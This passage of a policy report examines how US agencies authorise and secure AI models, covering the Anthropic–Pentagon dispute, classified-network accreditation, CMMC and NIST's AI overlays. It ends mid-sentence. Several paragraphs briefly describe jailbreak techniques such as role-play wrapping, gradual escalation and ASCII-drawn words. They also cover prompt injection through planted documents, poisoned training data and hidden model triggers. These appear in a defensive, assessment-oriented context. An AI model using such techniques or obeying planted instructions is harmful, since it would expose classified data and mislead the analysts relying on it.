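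Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the Pentagon wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes, including its most sensitive military and intelligence work. Anthropic wanted assurances that its two prohibitions would hold. It argued in court that the designation was arbitrary, unconstitutional and beyond the department's authority. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Vows Legal Fight Against Pentagon Sanction in AI Feud* (2026) described that authority as one the government normally reserves for foreign adversaries.

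The Pentagon had relied on two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts. In August a federal judge in San Francisco found one designation unlawful, and Axios reported that the government would probably appeal. The other designation rested on the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Hickey (2026) explained in *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon’s Supply Chain Risk Determination* that this law gives a company 60 days to challenge its exclusion in the federal appeals court in Washington.

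Anthropic lost that case on 25 September by two votes to one. The majority held that the department had "ample support" for finding that Claude's continued use posed a national security risk under the 2018 law. According to Press Rundown, Anthropic was considering further review, and the judges delayed the effect of their decision. Anthropic had won its case under the other law, and neither ruling was necessarily final.

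*D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), from the technology trade association CCIA, criticises the ruling for widening the meaning of "supply chain risk" and leaving contractors uncertain. The objection has some force. A planted backdoor is dangerous because the customer doesn't know about it, whereas Anthropic's restrictions were in a contract that the Pentagon could read. But the Pentagon has good reason not to depend on a company that could enforce its terms by cutting off the service during an operation, even if the terms are sensible.

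The ruling could also affect how much suppliers are willing to tell the government. A company that fears being labelled a risk may be slower to report a poisoned dataset or a hidden trigger in its own model.

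## How an AI system is authorised to run on a classified network

Even an agency that trusts its supplier can't use a model on a classified network until a named official accepts the remaining risk in writing, a step called authorisation to operate. The official bases this decision on evidence gathered under the Risk Management Framework, a NIST process that the CNSS has adopted for national security systems. NIST designed the framework for information systems in general, and it suits the servers around a model much better than the model itself.

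### GPT-4's route into the Top Secret cloud

The best documented commercial case is Azure OpenAI Service, through which Microsoft offers OpenAI's language models to its cloud customers. On 7 May 2024 Microsoft announced that it had installed GPT-4 in its Top Secret government cloud, which is air-gapped (not connected to the internet). CDO Magazine's *Microsoft Helps Pentagon Leverage GPT-4 in Secret Cloud, Without Internet* (2024) reported that the preparatory work took 18 months.

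The Pentagon could test the model at that point but not use it more widely. Microsoft's William Chappell declined to predict when that would change, because the government controls accreditation, according to DefenseScoop's *Microsoft deploys GPT-4 large language model for Pentagon use* (2024).

Microsoft announced the authorisation just over eight months later, on 16 January 2025, in *Unlocking new possibilities* (2025). The authorisation covered 26 products, including the OpenAI service, which by then offered a newer model, GPT-4o. Microsoft said that prompts, answers and training data stay inside the Top Secret cloud, where neither OpenAI nor other customers can access them, and that nobody uses them to train other models.

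The Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA), which sets the Pentagon's rules for cloud computing, then authorised the service for Secret data in early February 2025, according to *Azure OpenAI Service now authorized for all U.S. Government data classification levels* (Phillips, 2025). DISA had approved it for sensitive unclassified data in September 2024. Top Secret approval could come before Secret approval because the two networks have different rules and approving officials.

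The eight months are only the time between two announcements. Microsoft didn't publish the assessment or name the official who signed, so outsiders can't tell how much of that time was testing and how much was waiting. Classification may not explain most of the delay. Tucker (2026), in *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*, reported that the Pentagon approved an OpenAI product for unclassified work only after months of security testing.

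### Who does what

The main rulebook for choosing security controls is CNSS's *Categorization and Control Selection for National Security Systems* (2022), usually known as CNSSI 1253. It lists seven steps in the Risk Management Framework, starting with preparation.

| Step | Who does most of the work | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare | The agency's security leaders and the system's owner | A risk strategy and a list of the kinds of information involved |
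| Categorise | Owners of the information rate it, and the system's owner combines the ratings | Three ratings in the security plan |
| Select | The system's owner and security engineers | A list of controls, with reasons for every change to the baseline |
| Implement | Engineers and suppliers | Configuration records and an updated security plan |
| Assess | A security assessor | A report on which controls work |
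| Authorise | The authorising official | A signed decision with its reasons and conditions |
| Monitor | The system's owner and security staff | Logs, scan results and progress on unfinished repairs |

The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) sets the intelligence agencies' rules on assessment and authorisation in *Intelligence Community Information Environment Risk Management* (ICD 503). The current version, dated 25 October 2024, took effect while GPT-4 was waiting for approval in the Top Secret cloud.

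Under ICD 503, the authorising official must be a government employee and is normally the agency's chief information officer. The official appoints the assessor, who may not also make the authorisation decision. The official can authorise the system, authorise it with conditions or refuse. A deputy may decide only on systems whose failure would do low or moderate harm.

This separation gives the assessor some independence, but the assessor and the authorising official both act for an agency that may badly want the tool. Under ICD 503, the official must weigh security against the mission, the budget and the schedule. The White House is also pressing agencies to adopt AI quickly, so a cautious official may find it hard to refuse authorisation.

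A bad decision can also harm other agencies because their systems are connected. ODNI warns that a risk one agency accepts is effectively a risk for all. To avoid duplicated work, ICD 503 directs agencies to accept each other's assessments as far as practical and repeat tests only if their own official thinks it necessary. They should still test any differences in configuration. For a language model, those differences ought to include the standing instructions it receives and the archives it searches, because a model that behaves well with one agency's documents may not with another's.

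### Rating an analyst's assistant

CNSSI 1253 requires separate ratings for confidentiality, integrity and availability. Each rating is low if a loss would do limited harm, moderate if the harm would be serious, and high if it would be severe or catastrophic.

The assistant that Ruth used to search the Alder files is rated H-M-L for confidentiality, integrity and availability. A leak could expose an informant, so confidentiality is high. A wrong answer could mislead an analyst, but analysts are supposed to check the source documents, so integrity is moderate. If the assistant stops working, analysts can go back to ordinary searches, so availability is low.

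The owner of each kind of information rates it, and the system takes the highest rating for each property. If the assistant also searched a staff directory rated L-L-L, it would stay at H-M-L. If it searched live warning data rated M-H-H, it would become H-H-H. Managers may not lower a rating on the grounds that the resulting controls look expensive.

Civilian agencies use the highest of the three ratings to choose one baseline for the whole system. The CNSS keeps the ratings apart and links each control to the properties it protects. A control applies if any one of the three ratings calls for it. Here are some of the access controls for the H-M-L assistant:

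| Control | High confidentiality | Moderate integrity | Low availability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit failed login attempts (AC-7) | Required | Required | Required |
| Allow each account at most three sessions at once (AC-10) | Required | Required | No |
| Attach security labels to information (AC-16) | Required | Required | No |
| Stop encrypted data from bypassing traffic checks (AC-4(4)) | Required | No | No |
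| Restrict portable drives on outside systems (AC-20(2)) | Required | No | No |
| Decide access from facts about user and file (AC-3(13)) | No | No | No |
| Require two people to approve an action (AC-3(2)) | No | No | No |

The assistant needs the first five controls. The check on encrypted data is required only because the assistant's confidentiality rating is high. An alarm system rated moderate for confidentiality and integrity but high for availability (M-M-H) wouldn't need that check under CNSSI 1253, but would under the civilian method, which would treat the whole system as high.

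A high confidentiality rating alone requires most of the access controls, so the two lower ratings save little effort there. They probably save more on measures such as backup equipment, since an assistant that can be unavailable for a day doesn't need a standby data centre.

The CNSS baselines don't include the controls in the last two rows at any rating, although the NSA's 2024 guidance recommends both for AI systems. An agency has to add them itself unless an overlay does so.

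The baselines also leave out the special requirements for classified information, which the CNSS puts in a separate overlay. *Authorizing Official Program Guidance Documents*, published by the NRC, the civilian regulator of nuclear power, cites that overlay. CNSSI 1253 also mentions overlays for space platforms, intelligence and personal data. An AI overlay would be the obvious place for the two missing controls.

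After applying the overlays, the system's owner can tailor the list. The owner may drop a control if the risk it addresses doesn't exist, or replace it with another that does the same job, but may not drop it for lack of money or staff. Any control still missing goes into a plan of action, so the authorising official can see the gap before signing.

CNSSI 1253 may change soon. In June, Trump rescinded the 1990 directive that the CNSS had relied on to issue it. The White House's *National Policy for the Cybersecurity of National Security Systems* (NSPM-12, 2026) directs the CNSS to review all its existing policies by 10 September and to finish rescinding or harmonising them within another 90 days.

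### Cloud levels and cross-domain transfers

The Pentagon sorts cloud services by the most sensitive data they may hold. DISA's *Cloud Computing Security Requirements Guide* defines four impact levels:

- Level 2 is mainly for information approved for public release.
- Level 4 is for controlled unclassified information.
- Level 5 is for controlled unclassified information and for national security systems, which here must be unclassified ones.
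- Level 6 is for classified information up to Secret.

The current scheme doesn't use the missing numbers. It also excludes missions above Secret, according to DISA's *Cloud Computing Mission Owner SRG Overview* (2025), so Microsoft needed an authorisation under ICD 503 for its Top Secret cloud.

DISA can give a cloud provider a provisional authorisation at each level. According to Microsoft's *Department of Defense (DoD) Impact Level 6 (IL6)*, this allows the provider to host Pentagon missions. The authorisation covers the provider's part of the system, so a unit that builds an assistant on the service still needs its own authorisation to operate, covering its users, documents and settings.

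An air-gapped cloud also needs a way to receive new models, and analysts may need to send results to colleagues on a less classified network. Cross-domain solutions handle these transfers. The NSA's director sets the requirements for these products and tests them.

Moving data up to a more secret network is easier than moving it down. A one-way device can let files in while physically preventing anything from coming back. A scanner can check a model's signature and file format, but it can't find a trigger hidden in the model.

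Moving data down is harder because the equipment has to detect secrets. Like the filter on Ruth's answers, it could miss a secret phrased in different words.

Weights trained on secret documents are the worst case, because nobody can read through 2 terabytes of them to see what they reveal. The model should therefore probably stay on the more secret network permanently. If it develops a fault, its maker has to send engineers with security clearance to examine it there.

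### What a control checklist misses

An assessor can check most controls, such as disk encryption, by looking at a setting or trying to break a rule. A model's behaviour is harder to check because it varies with the wording of the question and the documents the model reads, and sometimes between two attempts at the same question. An assistant could meet every access control in CNSSI 1253 and still follow instructions that an attacker hid in a memo.

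Engineers assess an AI system through testing, evaluation, verification and validation. Testing means running the system and recording what it does, while evaluation means judging whether the results are good enough. Engineers verify the system by checking it against its specification, and validate it by checking that it does what its users need. An assistant might meet a specification to refuse 99 percent of forbidden requests but fail validation because its summaries leave out the reports that analysts most need.

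Red-teamers play the attacker, and *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2025) describes several techniques they could try, such as wrapping a request in a role-play, escalating slowly over a long conversation, or drawing a forbidden word with keyboard characters. They can also plant confusing text in documents that the model retrieves. On a classified network, planted text may matter most, because an outsider who can't log in may still get a document into the archive.

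Robustness tests change the input in less hostile ways. Testers might ask the same question in a hundred ways, add spelling mistakes or replace clean text with bad scans, and see whether the answers stay correct. The tests should also include ordinary requests, since a model can score well on security by refusing almost everything.

A red-team test that finds no leaks still leaves a good deal of uncertainty. Suppose red-teamers try 3,000 prompts and none of them extracts a secret. If the prompts are a random sample of the attacks the system will face, the testers can be 95 percent confident that fewer than about 1 in 1,000 such attacks would work. An attacker who could send 20,000 prompts might still expect up to 20 successes. Real attackers may do better than this estimate suggests, because they keep adjusting the prompts that nearly work instead of choosing them at random.

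ICD 503 calls for a comprehensive assessment of security and privacy controls, but it sets no tests for a model's behaviour. The standard testing methods that Trump ordered in NSPM-11 could supply such tests. Until agencies have those methods, the authorising official has to decide what testing is enough, and two officials could reasonably reach different answers about the same model.

### When the model or its tools change

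An authorisation covers a system as it was when the official signed it. Under the Risk Management Framework, the owner has to assess how each later change affects security, and a significant change can require a new authorisation decision. CNSSI 1253 and ICD 503 don't specify whether replacing the model counts as significant.

Microsoft has already made such a change in its classified clouds. On 15 January 2026, almost exactly a year after the Top Secret authorisation, it added a much newer model, GPT-5.2. Microsoft's *Announcing GPT-5.2 Availability in Azure for U.S. Government* (2026) says that customer demand influenced an accelerated release. It mentions no new authorisation, so the model may have come in under the service's existing approval.

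If the approval covers whatever model the service offers, new models can go into use quickly, but possibly before any official has looked at how they behave. If every new model has to wait eight months, analysts will always be using an old one, which may also be easier to trick. A sensible compromise would be for the official to make tests and pass marks a condition of the original authorisation. A new model could then go into use if it passed, but would need a new decision if it failed.

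The amount of retesting should depend on what changes:

- A new model on the same servers leaves most of the evidence about encryption and logins intact. The old results on its answers, refusals and resistance to prompt injection no longer apply.
- A new archive brings in another information owner, whose ratings could raise the system's category. It may also need an agreement on how to secure the connection.
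- A new tool can change what the system does. An assistant that only answers questions may deserve a moderate integrity rating, but one that can edit a target list probably deserves a high one, because its mistakes take effect before an analyst checks them.

That last change may be coming to the classified clouds. In September, Microsoft's *Advancing trusted AI innovation with Agents and new Azure OpenAI models* (2026) announced a service for building agents in Azure Government, along with three GPT-5.6 models. The announcement didn't cover the Secret and Top Secret clouds, but Microsoft had said in January that it was improving support for agents there.

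Checking permissions before the search also reduces retesting, because a new model can't reveal a Birch report it never receives. If the only protection is an instruction telling the model not to reveal information about Birch, testers have to repeat their tests on every new version.

### NIST's argument for continuous monitoring

In June 2026 NIST publicised a mathematical argument against securing an AI system once and then leaving it alone. Apostol Vassilev, a senior NIST scientist, made the argument in a paper published in a peer-reviewed journal in May. He adapted work by the logician Kurt Gödel, who showed in 1931 that no finite set of mathematical rules can prove every true mathematical statement.

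The main theorem concerns an idealised system with unlimited computing power that accepts prompts of any length. Vassilev treats its guardrails as a checker, a program that accepts a statement only if it can verify a proof of it. The system's policy forbids infinitely many prompts, because anyone can make a forbidden prompt longer by adding harmless words. The proof then works as follows:

1. Choose a large number n, and consider the statement that no program of length n or less can print a certain forbidden prompt. This is true of infinitely many forbidden prompts, because there are only finitely many programs that short and each prints at most one prompt.
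2. Suppose the checker could verify a proof of this statement for some prompt. Someone could then write a program that searches through all prompts and proofs until it finds such a case, and prints the prompt.
3. That program would be very short. Apart from a fixed amount of code, it only has to store n, and storing the number one million takes just 20 bits. For a large enough n, a program shorter than n would therefore print a prompt that no program that short can print, which is a contradiction.

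So the checker can never verify some true statements about forbidden prompts. Vassilev concludes that any policy will let some forbidden prompts through, and NIST describes the result as showing that no finite set of guardrails is universally robust.

That conclusion goes further than the proof. The statements that the checker can't verify are about the length of the programs that could print a prompt, and a filter can block the prompt without using that information. A filter that blocked everything would be perfectly robust, though useless. The conclusion is very plausible for filters that let ordinary questions through, but it needs a further argument about how such filters distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones.

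Real models also accept only prompts of limited length, so the number of possible prompts is finite. Vassilev offers a version of the theorem for this case too, but it is less convincing than his practical point that nobody has the resources to test every possible prompt.

The theorem doesn't give attackers a method for finding a prompt that works, and it doesn't show how many such prompts exist or how hard they are to find. Hardening a system can therefore still be worthwhile, as Vassilev stresses. The theorem also doesn't apply to information that the system doesn't contain.

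Experience supports the case for continuous monitoring more strongly. Vassilev cites a large public competition in 2025 in which prompt attacks on AI agents had a near-perfect success rate. He advises keeping red teams searching for new attacks, updating the guardrails whenever they find one, and limiting the damage and recovering quickly when an attack succeeds. The aim is to make new attacks cost more than attackers can afford. That could work well against criminals, but it is much harder to achieve against a state that will spend $1 billion on one operation. An agency with Top Secret data should therefore put particular effort into limiting the damage.

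### Reporting incidents

Other agencies benefit from monitoring only if they learn what it finds. NSPM-12 told the NSA's director to recommend standards for reporting incidents on national security systems, including thresholds for when an agency must report. The CNSS then had 60 days to update its policies, and agencies had 60 days from the standards' release to update theirs. Agencies send reports to the NSA's director or to the chief information officer for the Pentagon, the intelligence community or the federal government.

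The reporting thresholds will be difficult to set for AI. A stolen password or a disabled server is easy to recognise as an incident. If an assistant gives Ruth one sentence from a Birch report, nobody has broken in and she may not realise that she shouldn't have seen it. A leak that small might not be worth reporting, but the same fault could be exposing secrets at every agency that uses the model. A threshold based only on the harm at one agency would miss such a fault, so the standards should also require agencies to report faults that are likely to recur elsewhere.

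In October, the NSA, NIST and CISA recommended ten practices for handling incidents in which AI agents take significant actions their users didn't intend.

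## The Pentagon's AI security framework for contractors

The official who authorises a model on a classified network has little control over the copies that its developer keeps elsewhere. U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025) addresses those copies by requiring the Pentagon to develop a security framework for the AI it acquires and then make its contractors follow it. This is probably the closest thing in US law to a binding security standard for commercial model weights. But Congress wanted the Pentagon to base the framework on CMMC, and the Pentagon suspended the next phase of that scheme in July 2026.

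### What section 1513 covers

The framework has to address seven areas:

- risks to and from the Pentagon's workforce, including insider threats
- training, including on threats peculiar to AI
- supply-chain risks, such as counterfeit parts and data poisoning
- deliberate tampering with AI systems
- theft or accidental exposure of AI systems or data
- routine security management, including continuous monitoring and incident reporting
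- an evaluation of commercial products that monitor AI systems continuously

The item on insiders mentions only the Pentagon's own workforce. A contractor's engineer who copied the weights would have to come under theft.

The definition of "covered" technology includes any AI system the Pentagon acquires and the components involved in developing and deploying it. Congress listed source code, model weights, details of training methods, development data and the software for testing whether the system is trustworthy. If the Pentagon buys a commercial model, the definition could therefore include the weights on the developer's own servers, which the definition of a national security system excludes. Officials would still have to decide whether paying for access to a model counts as acquiring it.

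A "covered entity" is anyone who develops, deploys, stores or hosts such technology under a contract or other agreement with the Pentagon. Read literally, this definition excludes subcontractors whose only agreement is with the main contractor, such as a data centre, and laboratories that don't work for the Pentagon. A laboratory that does work for the Pentagon could still argue that the framework doesn't cover its unreleased models, which may be the ones most worth stealing, because the Pentagon hasn't acquired them.

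### The strictest tier and the cost of delay

Security under the framework must be proportional to the harm that theft or tampering would do. The Pentagon must give priority to the most capable systems, and its strictest requirements must provide protection "similar to" the protection given to national security systems.

It is hard to say how much protection that would be, because the CNSS requires far more for national security systems that hold Top Secret archives than for unclassified ones. If the Pentagon models its top tier on the unclassified systems, the tier might add fairly little to what a large contractor already does. If it uses the archives instead, the tier would come close to RAND's SL5, which RAND thought nobody could reach in 2024.

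Congress also required the Pentagon to fit the requirements to the particular technology and the contractor's task as narrowly as is practical, so a company that only stores weights should face different rules from one that trains the model. The Pentagon must also weigh the security benefits against any slowdown in AI development and deployment. Congress supplied no formula for this, and a contractor could use the provision to object to almost any measure that makes research less convenient. The best answer to such an objection would be an estimate of how much a theft would harm the country, but that is much harder to estimate than lost engineering time.

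To enforce the framework, the Pentagon must amend its purchasing rules, the Defense Federal Acquisition Regulation Supplement (DFARS), or take similar action. It must also implement the framework, as far as feasible, as an extension of its existing schemes, including CMMC. Crowell & Moring's *CMMC for AI?* notes that Congress set no deadline for either the framework or the contract rules. CMMC began with a provision in the defence act for 2020 and took effect only in late 2025.

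Purchasing rules bind only companies that want to sell to the Pentagon, but the administration has few other ways to impose security on AI developers. President Trump explicitly rejected licensing for AI development in his 2 June order, according to the Washington Examiner's *The Pentagon is cutting red tape*.

### CMMC's levels and scores

DefenseScoop's *DOD halts cybersecurity requirements for CMMC Phase 2* explains that CMMC made defence contractors prove they met existing requirements for protecting the Pentagon's information, but added no new security requirements. The table shows CMMC's three levels. Federal contract information is non-public information that a company receives or produces under a government contract.

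| Level | What it protects | Requirements | Who was to assess it | Since July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Federal contract information | 15 basic ones from federal purchasing rules | The company, every year | No change |
| 2 | Controlled unclassified information | 110 from NIST's SP 800-171, Revision 2 | The company or an accredited private assessor, every three years | The company only |
| 3 | Controlled unclassified information that the most capable attackers are likely to want | Level 2's, plus 24 from NIST's SP 800-172 | A Pentagon assessment centre, DIBCAC, every three years | On hold |

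Level 1 has no partial credit, so a company must meet all 15 requirements. At Level 2, a company starts with 110 points and loses one, three or five for each requirement it fails, depending on how much the failure matters. The deductions add up to 313, so a company that met none of the requirements would score -203.

A company with at least 88 points can get conditional status if its remaining gaps are minor. The company then has 180 days to close them, according to the Department of War, as the Pentagon now calls itself. It must also affirm its compliance every year.

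A false affirmation can be expensive. According to Secureframe's *CMMC News 2026* (2026), LOGZONE, an Alabama contractor that DIBCAC had scored at -170, agreed in June 2026 to pay $507,144 to settle allegations that it had knowingly submitted false claims on two Navy contracts while failing to meet their security requirements.

### A company that hosts a tuned model

Suppose a company called Larkfield licenses a language model from a larger developer and trains it further on 60,000 helicopter repair reports, so that Army mechanics can ask it about faults. The reports are controlled unclassified information. The service the mechanics log into needs a cloud authorisation, but CMMC applies to Larkfield's own network, where engineers tune the model and keep the reports and spare copies of the weights.

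CMMC protects those weights only if they count as controlled information or sit on the same systems as the reports. Controlled information includes information that a company creates for the government, if a law, regulation or government-wide policy requires or permits safeguards for it. The tuned weights may well qualify, but somebody at the Army has to decide whether they do. If nobody marks them, Larkfield could move them to a server outside the assessed network. The larger developer's original weights almost certainly don't qualify, because the developer didn't make them for the government.

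If the weights are within scope, Level 2 already requires a good deal of useful protection:

| Risk | What Level 2 requires | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| An intruder copies the weights | Limited access, multi-factor login, encryption, logs, control of portable drives | A limit on the number of copies or the speed of outgoing data |
| A user distils the model | Logs that link actions to users | A search for the patterns of distillation |
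| Someone plants false repair reports | Access limits and malware scans | Checks on the content of training data |
| The licensed model has a hidden trigger | General risk assessments and malware scans | Tests of how the model behaves |
| A document contains hidden instructions | Malware scans | Tests for prompt injection |

Most of the gaps exist because NIST wrote SP 800-171 to keep controlled information confidential, whereas poisoning and tampering compromise integrity. Revision 3 adds supply chain requirements, but CMMC still uses Revision 2.

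Suppose Larkfield assesses itself. It loses three points because its administrators and remote staff use multi-factor login but its office staff don't. It loses another three because its encryption software lacks government validation, and one point for each of two minor gaps. Its score is 102, well above 88, but it can't get conditional status until it fixes the login problem. The rules make an exception for unvalidated encryption, which can be fixed later. With the login fixed, Larkfield scores 105 and has 180 days to fix the rest.

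If a foreign intelligence service had inserted 250 poisoned reports into the 60,000, the score would still be 105. Section 1513 mentions data poisoning and tampering, so the new framework ought to cover such attacks. It should also settle whether the weights are within scope, since they are covered technology regardless of how the Army marks them.

### The pause

The Pentagon planned to introduce CMMC gradually. Self-assessments began in November 2025. Phase 2, with outside assessments at Level 2, was to start on 10 November 2026, and Level 3 assessments would have followed a year later.

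On 13 July 2026 the Pentagon's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, suspended Phase 2 and set up a task force to review the whole scheme within 60 days. Secureframe reports that contracting officers may now require only self-assessments and must remove requirements for outside assessments from open solicitations. They remove these requirements from existing contracts at the next renewal option or administrative change. The Pentagon still carries out selected assessments itself.

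In late October, Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026) reported that the task force had outlined several short- and medium-term steps. According to Hive Systems' *CMMC Pause*, they included clearer marking of controlled information, a move to Revision 3 and possibly a narrower restart of Phase 2, but the Pentagon had approved none of them.

The suspension was still in place in early December, when a Florida assessment firm sued the Pentagon. The firm argues that officials bypassed public rulemaking when they paused the independent checks (DiMolfetta, Wilkers and colleagues, 2026, *Cyber auditor sues Pentagon over pause on CMMC audit requirements*). It filed the suit a day before Davies's confirmation hearing for national cyber director.

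Some large contractors want certificates from their suppliers anyway. In April, L3Harris's missile business asked suppliers that handle controlled information to prove their certification by 30 July where the Pentagon contract required it. Private assessors can still issue certificates, so a smaller market for outside checks remains.

### Industry's objections and the replies

Contractors have objected mostly to CMMC in general, and mainly to its cost, but an AI extension would have the same problems. The Small Business Administration estimates that a small firm pays about $593,800 per certification if it needs an outside assessment and about $388,600 if it can assess itself, according to the law firm Troutman Pepper Locke (2026). Davies said the later phases could cost small and medium-sized businesses more than $7 billion a year. DefenseScoop reported that congressional auditors warned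 in March that some small firms might leave defence work.

The same estimates weaken the case for dropping the outside assessor, because a firm that assesses itself still pays about two-thirds as much. Presumably most of the money goes on security and paperwork. According to Hive Systems' summary of Federal News Network's reporting, many of the 997 responses in the Pentagon's internal summaries complained about software licences, specialised systems, documentation and uncertainty over what to protect, though some also mentioned assessors' fees. The government has required much of this security from contractors for years.

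The shortage of assessors is a better argument for delay. More than 100,000 companies would need an outside assessment every three years, but only about 100 organisations are approved to carry them out. Each would have to complete over 330 assessments a year, or more than one every working day. By the end of March 2026, they had issued 1,074 Level 2 certificates in total.

Companies also object to proving the same thing several times. A rule proposed in June would require nearly all federal contractors that handle controlled information to follow Revision 3, while CMMC uses Revision 2, so a company with civilian and military customers might have to satisfy both. The complaint seems reasonable and should be fairly easy to fix. The task force suggested recognising overlapping work under other frameworks, and The Cyber AB, which accredits CMMC's assessors, supports cutting duplicate documentation.

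Davies also objects that an assessment shows a company's security only on the day it takes place. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon pores over heaps of industry feedback on CMMC reform* quotes her as saying that "compliance doesn't equal security" and reports that she called for continuous checks. Her objection applies to AI, since a company may replace its model several times between assessments. But a self-assessment every three years has the same weakness, and the company has an interest in the result. *US Defense Contractors Admit Their CMMC Scores May Not Be Accurate* (Poireault, 2026) reported that contractors doubted their own scores even as those scores reached a record high. Assessors have asked how the Pentagon will now prove that contractors follow the rules, and Davies accepted that the Pentagon still has to work this out.

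These objections matter much less for the strictest tier of the AI framework. Only a handful of companies train the most capable models, and they can afford an assessment. DIBCAC could probably assess them all without private assessors. Section 1513 doesn't specify who should check compliance, but the assessor of a national security system can't also authorise it, so it would be odd to require similar protection from a company and then let it assess itself. The objections are stronger for a firm like Larkfield, where a short list of AI requirements added to its existing self-assessment may be the most that is practical.

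### What the Pentagon owes Congress

The Pentagon had to update Congress on section 1513 by 16 June 2026. It is unclear whether the Pentagon did so, because the update goes to the defence committees and the law doesn't require publication. By early December there was no public sign of the framework or of a draft contract rule. The suspension of CMMC may have delayed both, though Congress allowed the Pentagon to use other schemes if extending CMMC isn't feasible.

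U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025) required a department-wide policy to secure the Pentagon's own use of AI, also by 16 June. The policy must cover threats missing from CMMC, including prompt injection, jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards), model extraction and malicious code in model files. It must also set standards for testing, auditing and monitoring AI systems. A report on the Pentagon's current practices was due by 31 August. It should identify gaps and assess the risks from authorised and unauthorised AI software, including models from foreign countries of concern. It is unclear whether the Pentagon delivered either document.

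Section 1533 sets a later deadline, June 2027, for a team from across the department to develop a common framework for assessing AI models. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026), the framework will include performance standards, testing procedures, security requirements and compliance with the Pentagon's ethical principles for AI. It could supply the tests of behaviour that CMMC lacks. The Pentagon should use the same tests for contractors under section 1513 so that companies don't face another duplicate audit.

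Congress may also change CMMC through the defence act for 2027. The House passed its bill on 22 July, and it requires a Pentagon briefing on how CMMC affects small businesses. The Senate's bill stalled on 14 July, when a procedural vote failed 50 to 46. Neither bill had become law by late August.

Section 1626 of the Senate bill would give small businesses and new entrants grants of up to $100,000 for Level 2 assessments, from a total budget of $50 million. If every grant were the maximum, the money would reach 500 of the more than 120,000 small defence businesses that the Pentagon says CMMC affects. Each grant would then cover about a sixth of the estimated cost of an outside certification.

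## How the rules for ordinary federal AI systems compare

An AI model that ranks applicants for park ranger jobs at the Interior Department is subject mostly to rules from NIST and the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB), not to CMMC or CNSS rules. NIST's standards also matter for classified AI because they are the minimum for national security systems unless the CNSS decides otherwise.

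### What is in force and what is late

| Rules | Purpose | Binding on agencies | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST SP 800-53 | Catalogue of security and privacy controls for any system | Yes, through NIST's baselines | In force (Revision 5) |
| NIST's AI overlays | Adapt those controls to AI | No | An outline of one overlay, from January 2026 |
| NIST's cybersecurity profile for AI | Helps organisations set priorities | No | A preliminary draft, from December 2025 |
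| FedRAMP | Authorises cloud services for unclassified data | Yes | In operation |
| OMB memorandum M-25-21 | Governs how agencies adopt and use AI | Yes | In force since April 2025 |

SP 800-53 lists more than a thousand controls and optional additions to them. The CNSS selects from the same catalogue, so AC-7 means a limit on failed logins under both sets of rules. A civilian agency rates a system for confidentiality, integrity and availability, and the highest rating determines whether the whole system gets the low, moderate or high baseline.

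NIST is developing the overlays to fit the catalogue to AI. It first aimed to publish a draft of one overlay in early fiscal 2026, which began in October 2025. In January, NIST (2026) instead issued an annotated outline and promised the draft by the end of June, with all five volumes final in 2027 if resources allowed. The project's web page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, was updated on 20 October and still listed the January outline as the newest text. The update also renamed the project to comply with the order on "super intelligence".

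Work on the profile is also moving slowly. *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025) divides the subject into securing AI systems, using AI for defence and stopping attacks that use AI. NIST took comments until 30 January 2026 and held three working sessions in April and May. In mid-November, NIST's *Cyber AI Profile* page still listed its status as "Reviewing Comments". The next version should cover AI agents and zero trust more fully, according to an event notice from NTIA, the Commerce Department's telecommunications agency.

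On 9 November NIST (2026) published one related draft, a new edition of its taxonomy of attacks on AI that focuses on agents, and invited comments until 18 December. The taxonomy gives testers a common vocabulary but doesn't specify which controls an agency should install. The January outline links each control to numbered attacks in the 2025 edition, so NIST may have to revise those links before it publishes the overlay.

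### Three controls from the draft overlay

The January outline covers predictive AI, which estimates an outcome such as whether a machine will fail or an applicant will do well in a job. NIST chose to write this overlay before those for chatbots, developers and agents. The outline assumes that a breach would do moderate harm and that the agency already has the moderate baseline in place, though NIST asked reviewers whether that was a sensible starting point.

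NIST worked out 11 controls as examples and listed 48 more that it might include. Six of the 11 are not in the moderate baseline, so the overlay would add them. Nearly all the text about AI is in each control's "discussion", which explains the requirement without changing it. NIST suggested a specific setting for only one control and reworded none of the requirements. An agency could therefore follow the overlay and still have considerable freedom to decide what counts as passing.

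Assessors of federal systems examine documents, interview staff and test the systems. The examples below show how they might apply these methods to the Interior Department's ranking model.

The first control, least privilege (AC-06), gives each user only the access their work requires. The outline extends this to AI agents, training pipelines and the service that runs the model, and suggests a separate identity for each. The ranking service could read the model's file but not change it, and the training program could read old applications but not payroll records. An assessor would compare each account's permissions with the access it needs, then log in as the ranking service and try to overwrite the model. The assessor would also look for shared accounts, because when two programs use the same account, the logs can't show which one was using it.

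Impact analysis (CM-04) means studying the effects of a change before making it. NIST warns that minor configuration changes can greatly alter a predictive model's behaviour, so it extends the analysis to software libraries, data pipelines and the model's behaviour. For example, if an update to the program that extracts text from applicants' CVs made it skip the second column of two-column pages, some good applicants would rank lower even though the model hadn't changed. An assessor would pick several recent changes and check that somebody analysed each one beforehand. Running the same 500 CVs through the old and new versions would show whether the analysis had missed anything.

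The only setting NIST suggests is that agencies scan for vulnerabilities at deployment, after significant changes to the model or pipeline, and at intervals that depend on the risk. Such scans find flawed software more readily than bad answers. To address bad answers, the agency sets standards that a model should meet before deployment, under another of the 11 controls, on quality metrics (SA-15(01)).

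The control that comes closest to covering model weights is "Prevent Exfiltration" (SC-07(10)). It requires an organisation to prevent data from being taken out of a system without permission, and to test its defences periodically. NIST applies it to the deployed model's "algorithms, data structures, and training data", which presumably include the weights, although that word doesn't appear in the outline. The project page lists weights among the components that the overlays address.

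An assessor could test this control in two ways:

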